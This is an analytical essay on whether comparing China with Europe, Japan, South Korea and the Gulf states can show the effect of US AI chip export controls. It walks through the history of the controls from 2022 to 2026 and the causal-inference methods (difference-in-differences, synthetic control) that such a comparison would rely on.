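# What Europe, Japan, Korea and the Gulf reveal about US chip export controls on China

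## The chip controls and the argument from countries that escaped them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. These rules, the chip controls, are meant to hold back China's development of the most capable AI systems. China's AI developers trail the leading American laboratories, but so do developers in Europe (the EU and the UK), Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states (chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia). The United States never denied those countries chips in any comparable way, yet most of their developers trail the Chinese ones too. These comparison countries therefore seem useful for judging the effect of the controls, since they offer some evidence of how AI developers fare when they can buy the chips.

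### Why AI needs these chips

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. The work is nearly all simple arithmetic, and much of it can run at the same time, which suits the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia first built for computer games. Compute is the computing capacity used to develop, train and run AI models.

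DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in December 2024, illustrates how much computing an AI model can require. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that training the model took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. A single chip would have needed about 318 years; ten thousand chips could in principle finish in twelve days. At two dollars per chip-hour, the training cost $5.6 million, which many commentators mistook for the full cost of the model. That figure covers only the last, successful run. It excludes the hundreds of earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning and the computing needed to answer users' questions. Answering questions can require a lot of computing. DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users when its app became popular in early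 2025, and although the company blamed cyberattacks, CSIS thinks a shortage of computing capacity is far more likely.

Chip quality matters as well as quantity. Thousands of chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results, so slow links between them leave fast processors idle. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the US restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power to get the same result.

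A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, a level that keeps rising. At the start of 2025 CSIS cited estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year and better algorithms were tripling the effect, for a combined gain of nearly 14-fold. A laboratory with better algorithms still needs chips, because its rivals can run the same algorithms on more hardware. DeepSeek published most of its methods, and American companies were soon applying them. Many Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. A company in Paris or Seoul can start from one without paying for the original training.

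Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia, an American firm with roughly 90% of the market in early 2025, designs them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The most advanced production depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines, and China cannot buy them. China's main alternative is chips that Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures on older equipment. AI chips also need a special fast memory that is scarce, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. Supply has lagged behind demand since 2022, so the chips Nvidia does not sell to China go to other buyers, who are overwhelmingly American according to CSIS.

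Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents because chips differ in speed. A chip half as fast as the H100, the Nvidia chip that led the market in 2023, counts as half a unit. Summaries in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the American share of AI compute installed since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including the comparison countries. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

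### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The first package of controls, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both total processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed below one of the limits.

Nvidia adapted its chips to the export controls with little new engineering. Its chips contain tiny fuses that the company can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off a defective part. CSIS describes how Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100 chips, which slowed their connections to other chips without reducing their processing power, and sold them to China as the A800. The H800, a reduced version of the H100, took some re-engineering but no long development. Both chips were legal, and both were close enough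 to the originals that Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle those in. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem internally by December 2022, but new thresholds blocked the A800 and H800 only in October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, though that figure includes chips that few people use for AI.

DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, which this loophole let Nvidia sell legally to China for a year. CSIS treats DeepSeek's success as largely a delayed effect of the flaws in the 2022 rules. Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek's models as proof of failure, but the models are weaker evidence about the rules that followed.

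After October 2023, Chinese buyers had three ways to get American computing power. They could buy the H20, a still weaker chip that Nvidia designed to fit the new limits. They could also smuggle chips. CSIS's industry sources dated large-scale smuggling of H100s to early 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way through 2025. Epoch's median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Finally, they could rent chips in a data centre abroad. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, exports to companies headquartered in China have required a licence since November 2023, wherever those companies operate. But a rule on chip exports does not clearly cover a customer who only uses another company's chips remotely.

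Policy then changed direction more than once. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls no longer presumes that it will refuse a licence for chips of the H200's class. It decides case by case, on several conditions:

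- The chip must stay below a ceiling on processing performance and another on memory bandwidth.
- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States, and they may not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave.
- The Chinese customer must screen who uses them, including remotely.

Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, among them Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in storage in Hong Kong pending China's permission. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates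 about as fast, so the Hong Kong stock alone comes close to Epoch's median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the shipments had stopped but gave no reason.

That same week the government also restricted chip rental. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of processing performance, which works out at roughly 570 chips at the ceiling of the January rule. The largest AI cluster in early 2025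 had 200,000 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that would also have covered the comparison countries, but which the Trump administration declined to enforce.

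As of early December 2026, American companies cannot sell China their most advanced chips, Nvidia's Blackwell generation. They can sell the H200 under licence, but Nvidia has no plans to ship any. Congress may soon write part of this into law. In July, lawmakers began adding three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing protested, as Chow describes in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). One of the measures would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months. The last senator whose approval the lawmakers needed gave it on 3 December, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

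### Three claims about the controls

Set beside the record of the comparison countries, this history gives rise to three claims.

1. Countries with free access to chips also trail the United States, so chip denial cannot be the whole reason that China trails.
2. China does better than those countries despite denial, so the controls must be weak.
3. China would have done better still without the controls.

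A supporter of the controls can accept the first of these fairly easily, because it rules out only the view that chips explain everything. Chips could still explain a tenth of China's gap or nine tenths. The main disagreement is between the other two. One calls the controls weak because China outperforms Europe or Japan, which compares China with other countries. The reply depends on how China would have done without the controls, which nobody has observed.

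Defenders of both positions cite China's own record. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail, because smuggling is widespread and developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek. CSIS, however, considers it entirely possible that China would already be ahead without the controls, since before they were imposed leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much as American ones on data centres and producing more AI patents. Asked about funding in July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money was no obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Liang had an interest in saying so, but he was also in a good position to know.

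Policy depends heavily on which side is right, but finding the controls weak would not settle what to do. They might be weak because chips still reach China, in which case the remedy is to close the gaps. Many American lawmakers take this view. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes bills to track chips after sale and to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. But if the controls are weak because chips matter less than the policy's designers supposed, tighter enforcement would achieve little, and the United States would be giving up sales and influence for little benefit.

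Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, bases his case on the loss of American influence. His *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to a Senate committee on 3 December argues that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market at home. In the same article, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI laboratory Anthropic, argues that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. If China would have done much better with free access, each H200 licence has a strategic downside for the United States, and Amodei has the stronger case. Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Huang's company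 sells the chips and Amodei's competes with the laboratories that would use them.

Several of the comparison countries' governments are funding national AI programmes in which chips are a large expense. If their developers fell behind while they could buy chips, more chips may not be what those programmes most need.

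## What a comparison between countries can prove

The effect of the chip controls is the difference between what happened to China's AI sector and what would have happened without them:

*effect = China's actual outcome − China's counterfactual outcome*

The outcome could be the benchmark score of China's best model, or anything else that the controls might change. Testers can measure the actual outcome by running Chinese models. Nobody can measure the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened without the controls, because the controls took effect. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) follows the statistician Paul Holland in calling this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Better benchmarks or better intelligence about Chinese data centres would not solve it, because they would only improve measurements of what did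 happen.

The counterfactual also depends on which policy is removed. Alberto Abadie (2021) notes in *Using Synthetic Controls* that a policy's effect depends on when it starts and on its other features, and that the effect can build up or fade over time. The 2022 rules, which left the A800 and H800 on sale, may have had a much smaller effect than the rules that replaced them. "Without the controls" could also mean either that China had been free to buy chips since October 2022 or that the United States lifted its rules today. Beijing itself now limits imports of the H200, so lifting the rules today might change little even if they have hurt China a great deal since 2022.

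People who argue about the controls often make claims about what would have happened without them. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Gregory Allen thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without the chip ban the first cluster of a million AI chips would be built in China. Allen is an adviser at CSIS and knows the industry well, but this is an informed guess. The comparison countries seem to offer firmer evidence because anyone can look up how they did. A control comparison uses countries like these as stand-ins for a China without the controls, so its reliability depends on how well they fit that role.

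### Mill's method of difference

The oldest formal version of this idea is the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), considered the most perfect method of experimental inquiry. It requires two cases that are alike in everything except the factor under study. If their outcomes differ, that factor must be the cause, or at least a necessary part of it. A chemist can arrange such a pair in a laboratory.

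Mill doubted that anyone could find two nations that differed only in one policy, and his example was trade policy. If two nations had the same resources, people, habits and laws, except that one had a protective tariff, and that nation were richer, the tariff would have to be the reason. But policies have causes too, so two nations that were alike in everything else would also have the same tariff. Any difference in policy is therefore a sign of other differences, which may themselves affect wealth.

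China did not choose the chip controls, but its strength in AI still complicates comparisons with other countries. The United States targeted China because it was the main US rival in AI, with a sector strong enough to worry about. Washington saw no similar reason to hold back Japan. That strength also raises China's results, which makes it a confounder, meaning a difference between the compared countries, other than the policy, that also affects the outcome.

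Mill also considered a looser design, which is closer to the argument from the comparison countries. One nation restricts trade and is richer than several free-trading nations, each of which shares some of its circumstances. Mill argued that those circumstances could still explain its wealth, because it might combine advantages that the others have only in part. The comparison therefore does not prove that the restrictions made it rich. In the same way, China could have engineers as good as one country's and investors as rich as another's, and do better than both because it has the two together, even while the controls were holding it back.

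### Difference-in-differences

Economists who cannot find matching countries often compare changes instead of levels. The standard technique is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular research design for causal questions without an experiment. With Europe as the comparison, the formula is:

*estimated effect = (China after − China before) − (Europe after − Europe before)*

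The formula assumes that, without the controls, China would have gained exactly as much as Europe did. China's counterfactual score is then its score before the controls plus Europe's gain. The estimated effect of the controls is China's actual score minus that counterfactual score.

The figures in the following example are invented. They are scores on an imaginary benchmark before and after the controls.

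| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, with the controls | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Europe | 45 | 55 | +10 |
| China, without the controls (nobody can observe this) | 50 | 95 | +45 |

Difference-in-differences gives 30 − 10 = +20, as if the controls had helped China by 20 points. In truth they cost it 15 points, since it reached 80 instead of 95. The estimate is too high by 35 points, and this bias has a simple source. Without the controls China would have gained 45 points, and Europe gained only 10. In general:

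*estimated effect = true effect + (China's gain without the controls − Europe's gain)*

Here that is 20 = −15 + 35. The estimate is right only if the bracket is zero, an assumption called parallel trends. Roth and colleagues illustrate it with American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A researcher who compares them with the other states must assume that, without the expansion, coverage would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

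Parallel trends is a weaker requirement than Mill's, because the countries may start from different levels. China's five-point head start in the example doesn't bias the comparison, since it cancels when each country's earlier score is subtracted from its later one. But an advantage that makes a country improve faster would bias it, and China's advantages in AI could easily be of this kind. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first controls, and investment in AI surged around the world. A country with large technology firms and many engineers could gain more from that boom than a country without them. Abadie describes a model in which the same worldwide shock affects countries differently, depending on characteristics that researchers may not observe. Difference-in-differences accounts for such characteristics only if their influence stays constant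 over time, which it doesn't when a boom suddenly makes capital and talent more valuable.

In the example, the controls hurt China if, without them, its score would have risen over 20 points more than Europe's. The four observable scores contain no information about whether this would have happened.

Researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel before the policy began. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence, and that passing one does not establish that the trends would have stayed parallel. Some newer methods replace the assumption of parallel trends with a limit on how far the trends would have diverged without the policy, such as the largest divergence seen before it. This is sensible for many policies, but the years before October 2022 also came before the boom, so the divergence in those years may be a poor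 guide to what followed.

The comparison also depends on the policy having no effect before it starts, because otherwise the "before" score already contains part of that effect. Allen gives the example of YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker that began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its production. The campaign occupied more than 800 people full time at the company and its suppliers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC yet, but it acted because it feared they would come. Where there are signs of anticipation, Abadie recommends moving the start of the policy back to a date before anyone reacted to it. For China that could mean 2018, when US measures against the telecoms company ZTE alarmed Chinese leaders, but there were no modern chatbots to compare then.

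### Synthetic control

Europe may be a poor match for China on its own, and so may Japan, but some mixture of them could be a better one. Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced this idea in 2003, in a study of the economic costs of conflict in the Basque Country. Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller developed it in 2010 to study a Californian tobacco programme. A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated places:

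*counterfactual outcome = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ*

Each Y is the outcome in one comparison country, and each w is that country's weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The researcher chooses the weights that make the blend most closely resemble the treated country before the policy. After the policy starts, the weights stay fixed, and the estimated effect is the difference between the treated country's outcome and the blend's.

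Abadie works through the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income in West Germany. The best blend was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. West Germany's output per head averaged $15,809 in the 1980s, compared with $15,802 for the blend and $13,669 for a simple average of the 16 available countries. The blend followed West Germany closely from 1960 to 1990. West Germany then fell below it, and the shortfall is the estimated cost of reunification. As a test, the researchers repeated the calculation as if reunification had happened in 1980. The blend still tracked West Germany through the 1980s, and the gap opened at about the time of the actual reunification.

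A blend that has matched a country well for thirty years is a believable stand-in for it afterwards. The match also relaxes the assumption of parallel trends, because a blend that reproduces a country's whole path probably shares the hidden characteristics that shaped it. But an average can't exceed its largest component, so no blend will match a country that lies beyond all the others on some important measure. In the invented example, China scored 50 before the controls and Europe 45. If Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states had all scored below 45, no set of weights could have produced a 50.

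China may lie outside the range of the comparison countries in several ways, most obviously in size. Allen observes that its home market alone is large enough for globally competitive economies of scale, which was not true of South Korea or Taiwan when they built their industries. For many outcomes, researchers can correct for size by measuring per person, as Abadie and his colleagues did with income. This works poorly for frontier models because training one takes a great many chips, engineers and dollars in one place. A small country with as many AI engineers per person as China would still have far fewer in total.

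When no combination of other countries can match a country's outcome level, researchers can try to match its growth instead. Abadie accepts this in some cases, but it requires assuming that countries at different levels would have grown alike, which is close to the parallel trends assumption. If no combination gives a credible approximation, he advises against using synthetic control.

### Why the United States cannot stand in for China

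The United States is an unsuitable comparison, even though adding it would bring China back within range because it is the one country with a stronger AI sector. All of these methods assume that the policy has no spillovers, meaning effects on countries it did not target, but the controls affect the United States directly. Most of the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China go to American buyers, and American laboratories compete with the Chinese ones that the controls are meant to slow. The US government was also supporting its own chip and AI industries in the same years. American progress since 2022 therefore does not show how a country unaffected by the controls would fare. If the controls sped up American developers, a comparison with the United States would exaggerate the harm to China.

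The usual measure of China's progress is the capability gap, the number of months by which its best model trails the best American one. Anyone who treats a change in that gap as the effect of the controls is doing difference-in-differences with the United States as the comparison country, and many people do this without noticing. If the gap shrank from twelve months to eight, the controls could still have worked, because without them it might have shrunk to two. A growing gap would not prove that they worked, since it might have grown anyway.

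*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares how often developers forked Chinese and US software projects related to language models, that is, made their own copies to modify. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States, a difference of 0.131. The divergence was largest around the export-control episodes that directly limited access to advanced chips. That timing makes it more plausible that the controls played a part, but the paper rightly describes only an association. Forks also measure how developers work, and they can increase without a country building better models.

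Spillovers to the comparison countries would also matter, but they do not always ruin an estimate. German reunification may have drawn demand and investment away from Austria. That would have lowered the blend and made West Germany's loss look smaller than it was, so Abadie could treat the estimate as a lower bound. Likewise, a comparison with Europe overstates the harm to China if the controls left more chips for European laboratories, and understates it if they made chips harder for Europeans to get.

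### The problem of having a handful of countries

Even with a perfect stand-in, a difference in outcomes could be due to chance. A national score usually depends on the best model from one or two companies, and a single good release can raise it sharply. Abadie notes that a policy's effect is hard to detect when it is no larger than the outcome's usual fluctuations.

The usual test for synthetic controls is a placebo test. The researcher pretends that the policy hit each comparison country in turn, builds a blend for it from the others, and records how far the country departs from its blend. If many untouched countries show departures as large as the treated country's, the result could easily be due to chance. The p-value is the share of all countries, including the treated one, with a departure at least that large, so it can never fall below one divided by the number of countries.

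The six comparison countries are the EU (counted as one), the UK, Japan, South Korea, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Adding China makes seven, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/7, or about 14%. Researchers conventionally want 5% or less, which would take at least 19 comparison countries. The German study had 16, so its minimum was about 6%. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reviewed 31 synthetic control studies and found that small samples are common.

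Counting the EU's 27 members separately would add little evidence. Mill thought that people rely too much on the number of instances. Another instance of the same kind rules out no new explanation, and one that rules out a rival cause is more useful than many that do not. The most useful case would be a country with China's capital, talent and market that could also buy chips freely, but only the United States fits that description.

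### When something other than chips runs short

The comparison countries also differ from China in what constrains them most. An input is the binding constraint if its shortage currently limits output, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. The following figures, also invented, assume the extreme case in which output equals the scarcest of three inputs, just as the number of complete bicycles depends on whichever part runs out first.

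| | Chips | Capital | Talent | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 10 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| China, with the controls | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| China, without the controls | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Europe has twice as many chips as China but produces less, because it runs out of capital first. China produces 2 more than Europe, even though the controls reduce its output by 2. Europe's output would stay at 3 whether its chips doubled to 20 or were cut to 5, the limit China faces. The same limit reduces China's output by more than a quarter. An observer who saw only the first two rows could miss this difference and conclude that chips hardly matter for either of them.

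The example does not show that the controls have a strong effect in reality. If China's capital were 5 instead of 7, its output would be 5 with or without the controls. Even with capital of 7, the harm is limited, because chips beyond 7 units would not raise output. The effect therefore depends on what China itself is short of, which Europe's experience cannot show.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are short of chips. Allen cites Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called limited graphics cards and computing resources the most severe problem. DeepSeek's founder had said much the same the year before. Both companies would gain from looser controls, so their researchers' work is perhaps better evidence than their executives' statements. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls China's relative research emphasis grew in areas that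 save computing power, such as compressing models and making them cheaper to run. A chip shortage would encourage such work, but cheaper models are attractive even without one.

In practice, inputs can partly replace one another. Good engineers can get more out of fewer chips, and money can pay for smuggled or rented ones. The controls therefore do less damage than in the example, but Europe is still no better a guide, because a chip shortage does the most harm where the other inputs are plentiful.

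### Necessary and sufficient causes

A cause is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. If a country with free access to chips trails the United States, then denial of chips is not necessary for a lag. If China outperforms such a country while under the controls, then denial is not sufficient to push China below it. One clear case is enough for each conclusion, and neither requires assuming parallel trends.

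Denying China chips could still hold it back, even if Europe lags without being denied them. The same effect can have different causes in different places, which Mill called the plurality of causes. Europe may lag because it lacks capital, and China because it lacks chips. When an effect sometimes occurs without a particular cause, Mill wrote, one cannot conclude "that, when present, it does not contribute its share". Smoking, for example, causes many cases of lung cancer, although people who have never smoked also get the disease.

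Critics of export controls can make the same mistake in the other direction. Some say the controls speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, and they point to its progress in chipmaking since the controls began. Allen replies that China also made rapid gains in solar cells and electric vehicles, where the United States applied no export controls and sometimes helped the Chinese supply chain grow, so controls are not necessary for rapid Chinese progress. He does not claim that controls would have stopped China in those industries, and he warns against using quick anecdotes to decide what would have happened in either case.

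The comparison countries are more useful for finding out what else holds AI developers back. If capital, talent, ecosystem and market size explain why Europe or Japan trails, researchers can ask how far China shares those weaknesses. The controls might then account for the rest of China's lag. Mill called this approach the method of residues and did not trust it by itself. He argued that a researcher can subtract the effects of three or four causes, but never of all causes except one. Anyone who attributes the remainder to chips therefore also needs direct evidence that a chip shortage slowed Chinese developers.

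## How far the comparison countries were free of the controls

The comparison assumes that developers in these countries could get as many chips as they wanted, which requires more than the absence of a ban. A company in Seoul that wants 10,000 H100s needs legal permission for the sale, enough available supply from Nvidia, and the money and electricity to use the chips. The controls affect permission, a worldwide shortage affects supply, and whether a company places an order at all depends largely on its capital.

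If South Korea was allowed to buy chips but Nvidia had too few to sell, that shortage, rather than export controls, could explain part of South Korea's lag. A country that could have bought chips but bought few shows how developers fare with little compute, but it doesn't show that compute is of little use.

### Europe, Japan and South Korea

The controls of October 2022 applied only to China and Macau. A year later the Commerce Department extended them to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Japan, South Korea, the UK and the EU's members were not on the list, so their companies could still buy H100s without a licence. Chinese-owned companies in those countries, such as a German subsidiary of Tencent, did need a licence.

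In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration nearly ended this arrangement for much of the EU. It issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the worldwide licensing scheme also called the AI Diffusion Rule. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, describes its three tiers:

- Eighteen allies, including the UK, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, kept practically unlimited access.
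- Most other countries faced a cap on the computing power they could import.
- Adversaries, including China, remained effectively shut out.

Each middle-tier country was capped at 790 million units of the US government's measure of processing performance, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) converts into roughly 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. A country could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. Companies that accepted security conditions could also apply for their own allowances, which did not count towards the national total. Fifty thousand H100s could in principle repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in under two and a half days, so the cap would have left a small country room to train good models, but it would have been a serious obstacle at the frontier. Microsoft alone reportedly bought 485,000 Nvidia chips of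 that generation in 2024, according to Davies's *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*.

The tiers divided the EU. Ten members, including Germany, France, Spain and Belgium, were in the top tier, and the other 17, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece, were in the middle tier. Goods normally cross the EU's internal borders without customs checks, so it was unclear whether a German buyer would need a licence to move its chips to Austria. Hmaidi and Chang observed in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress* that a cloud company with Austrian customers might have built its data centre in Germany instead. They thought the national quotas were high enough to make little difference in the short run.

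The quotas never applied. The Federal Register's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) formally took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply with its main duties. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration abandoned the framework and told its enforcement officers not to apply it (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The administration promised a replacement, but none had appeared by June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The worldwide licence requirement stayed on the books until the formal rescission in November 2026, though it was largely unenforced outside the countries that the 2023 rule already covered.

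The framework may still have disrupted some plans in the four months when companies expected it to apply. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, shipments would have counted towards national caps from 1 January 2025, so a Polish buyer could not have avoided the cap by ordering early. But Mistral, the EU's best-known developer of large models, is from France, which was in the top tier, so any effect on the best European models was probably very small.

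### The Gulf states

The Gulf states lost their unrestricted access to chips in 2023. Inquirer Business reports in *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia and AMD* that between May and July of that year, the US government told Nvidia it needed licences to sell some A100s and H100s to certain customers, including some in the Middle East. The October 2023 rule made licences a general requirement. The law firm ArentFox Schiff lists the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman among the countries the rule newly covered. US officials worried that Chinese companies would get chips, or remote access to them, through countries with close commercial and research ties to China.

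CSET expected the government to approve most licence applications under the rule unless the buyer was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud would probably get its H100s, but one owned by Alibaba would not. But according to Winter-Levy, the government granted some licences only after months of negotiation. G42, the UAE's largest AI company, had to divest from Chinese firms, remove its Huawei technology and partner with Microsoft.

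These conditions make G42 hard to classify. The wait probably held the company back, but it gained a powerful American partner that it might not otherwise have had. Gulf developers could also rent computing power abroad, as Chinese developers did. They faced limits on buying the best chips that Japanese developers did not, but they were not shut out of the market as Chinese developers were.

Washington dropped the Diffusion Framework in May 2025 but kept the 2023 licence requirement. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that it also reached a preliminary agreement that month to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that the first licences under the deal, issued in October, covered several billion dollars' worth of chips for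 American customers such as Oracle to use in the UAE. Counts of chips in the Gulf therefore overstate the number available to Gulf developers for their own models.

Gulf companies had to wait until 19 November 2025 for approval (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, and the department would monitor compliance. A Blackwell chip does at least twice the work of an H100, so each company's approval was larger than the standard three-year cap that the Diffusion Framework would have set for that company's entire country.

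The UAE gained much broader access on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can too, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply again. If G42, the UAE's main AI developer, becomes a US company, it will no longer be a clear example of what a country outside the United States can achieve.

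Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, including state-owned corporations and the contractors and grantees of the exempt government agencies. This exclusion is significant because the state pays for much of the country's AI research. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), so some of the money behind its AI programme will add to computing capacity in the United States. Saudi Arabia got no such exemption and still needs licences.

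Export permission has also come well before working hardware. G42 plans a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE. Its first 200 megawatts were not yet operating in late October 2026 but were due to start by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

The table sets out who could legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and when.

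| Period | UK, Japan, South Korea | EU | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to mid-2023 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Mid-2023 to November 2025 | Free | Free, apart from the caps for 17 members that never applied | Licence needed, with long delays | Licence needed, with long delays |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | Free | Free | Licence needed; G42 approved for up to 35,000 chips | Licence needed; Humain approved for up to 35,000 chips |
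| Since July 2026 | Free | Free | Free for approved buyers | Licence needed |

Judged only by whether they were allowed to buy the chips, the UK, Japan and South Korea are clean comparisons for the whole period since October 2022. So is the EU, with slight doubt about early 2025 for the 17 members that faced caps. The two Gulf states are clean comparisons only until mid-2023, when they came under a milder version of the controls on China. That gave them less than a year, which is hardly enough time to order chips, install them and train a large model.

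Using the Gulf as a comparison would probably understate the effect of the controls. Suppose they lowered China's score on some benchmark by 15 points and licensing lowered the UAE's by 5. Even if the two countries would otherwise have improved equally, the comparison would show a loss of only 10 points. It would instead overstate the effect if G42 gained more from its partnership with Microsoft than it lost from licensing delays.

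### Where the chips denied to China went

Permission to buy Nvidia's chips was of limited use while the company had too few for everyone. Gregory Allen argues in the CSIS study that chips denied to China went mostly to American buyers. His argument depends on this shortage, because a lost Chinese order lets other customers get chips sooner only when demand exceeds supply.

The chip shortage has continued. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, an article from CNAS, a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026. Anthropic tightened its limits on paying users at peak hours in March 2026 because it lacked capacity. By May it had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Companies willing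 to pay a competitor that much would presumably buy most of any chips that China could not.

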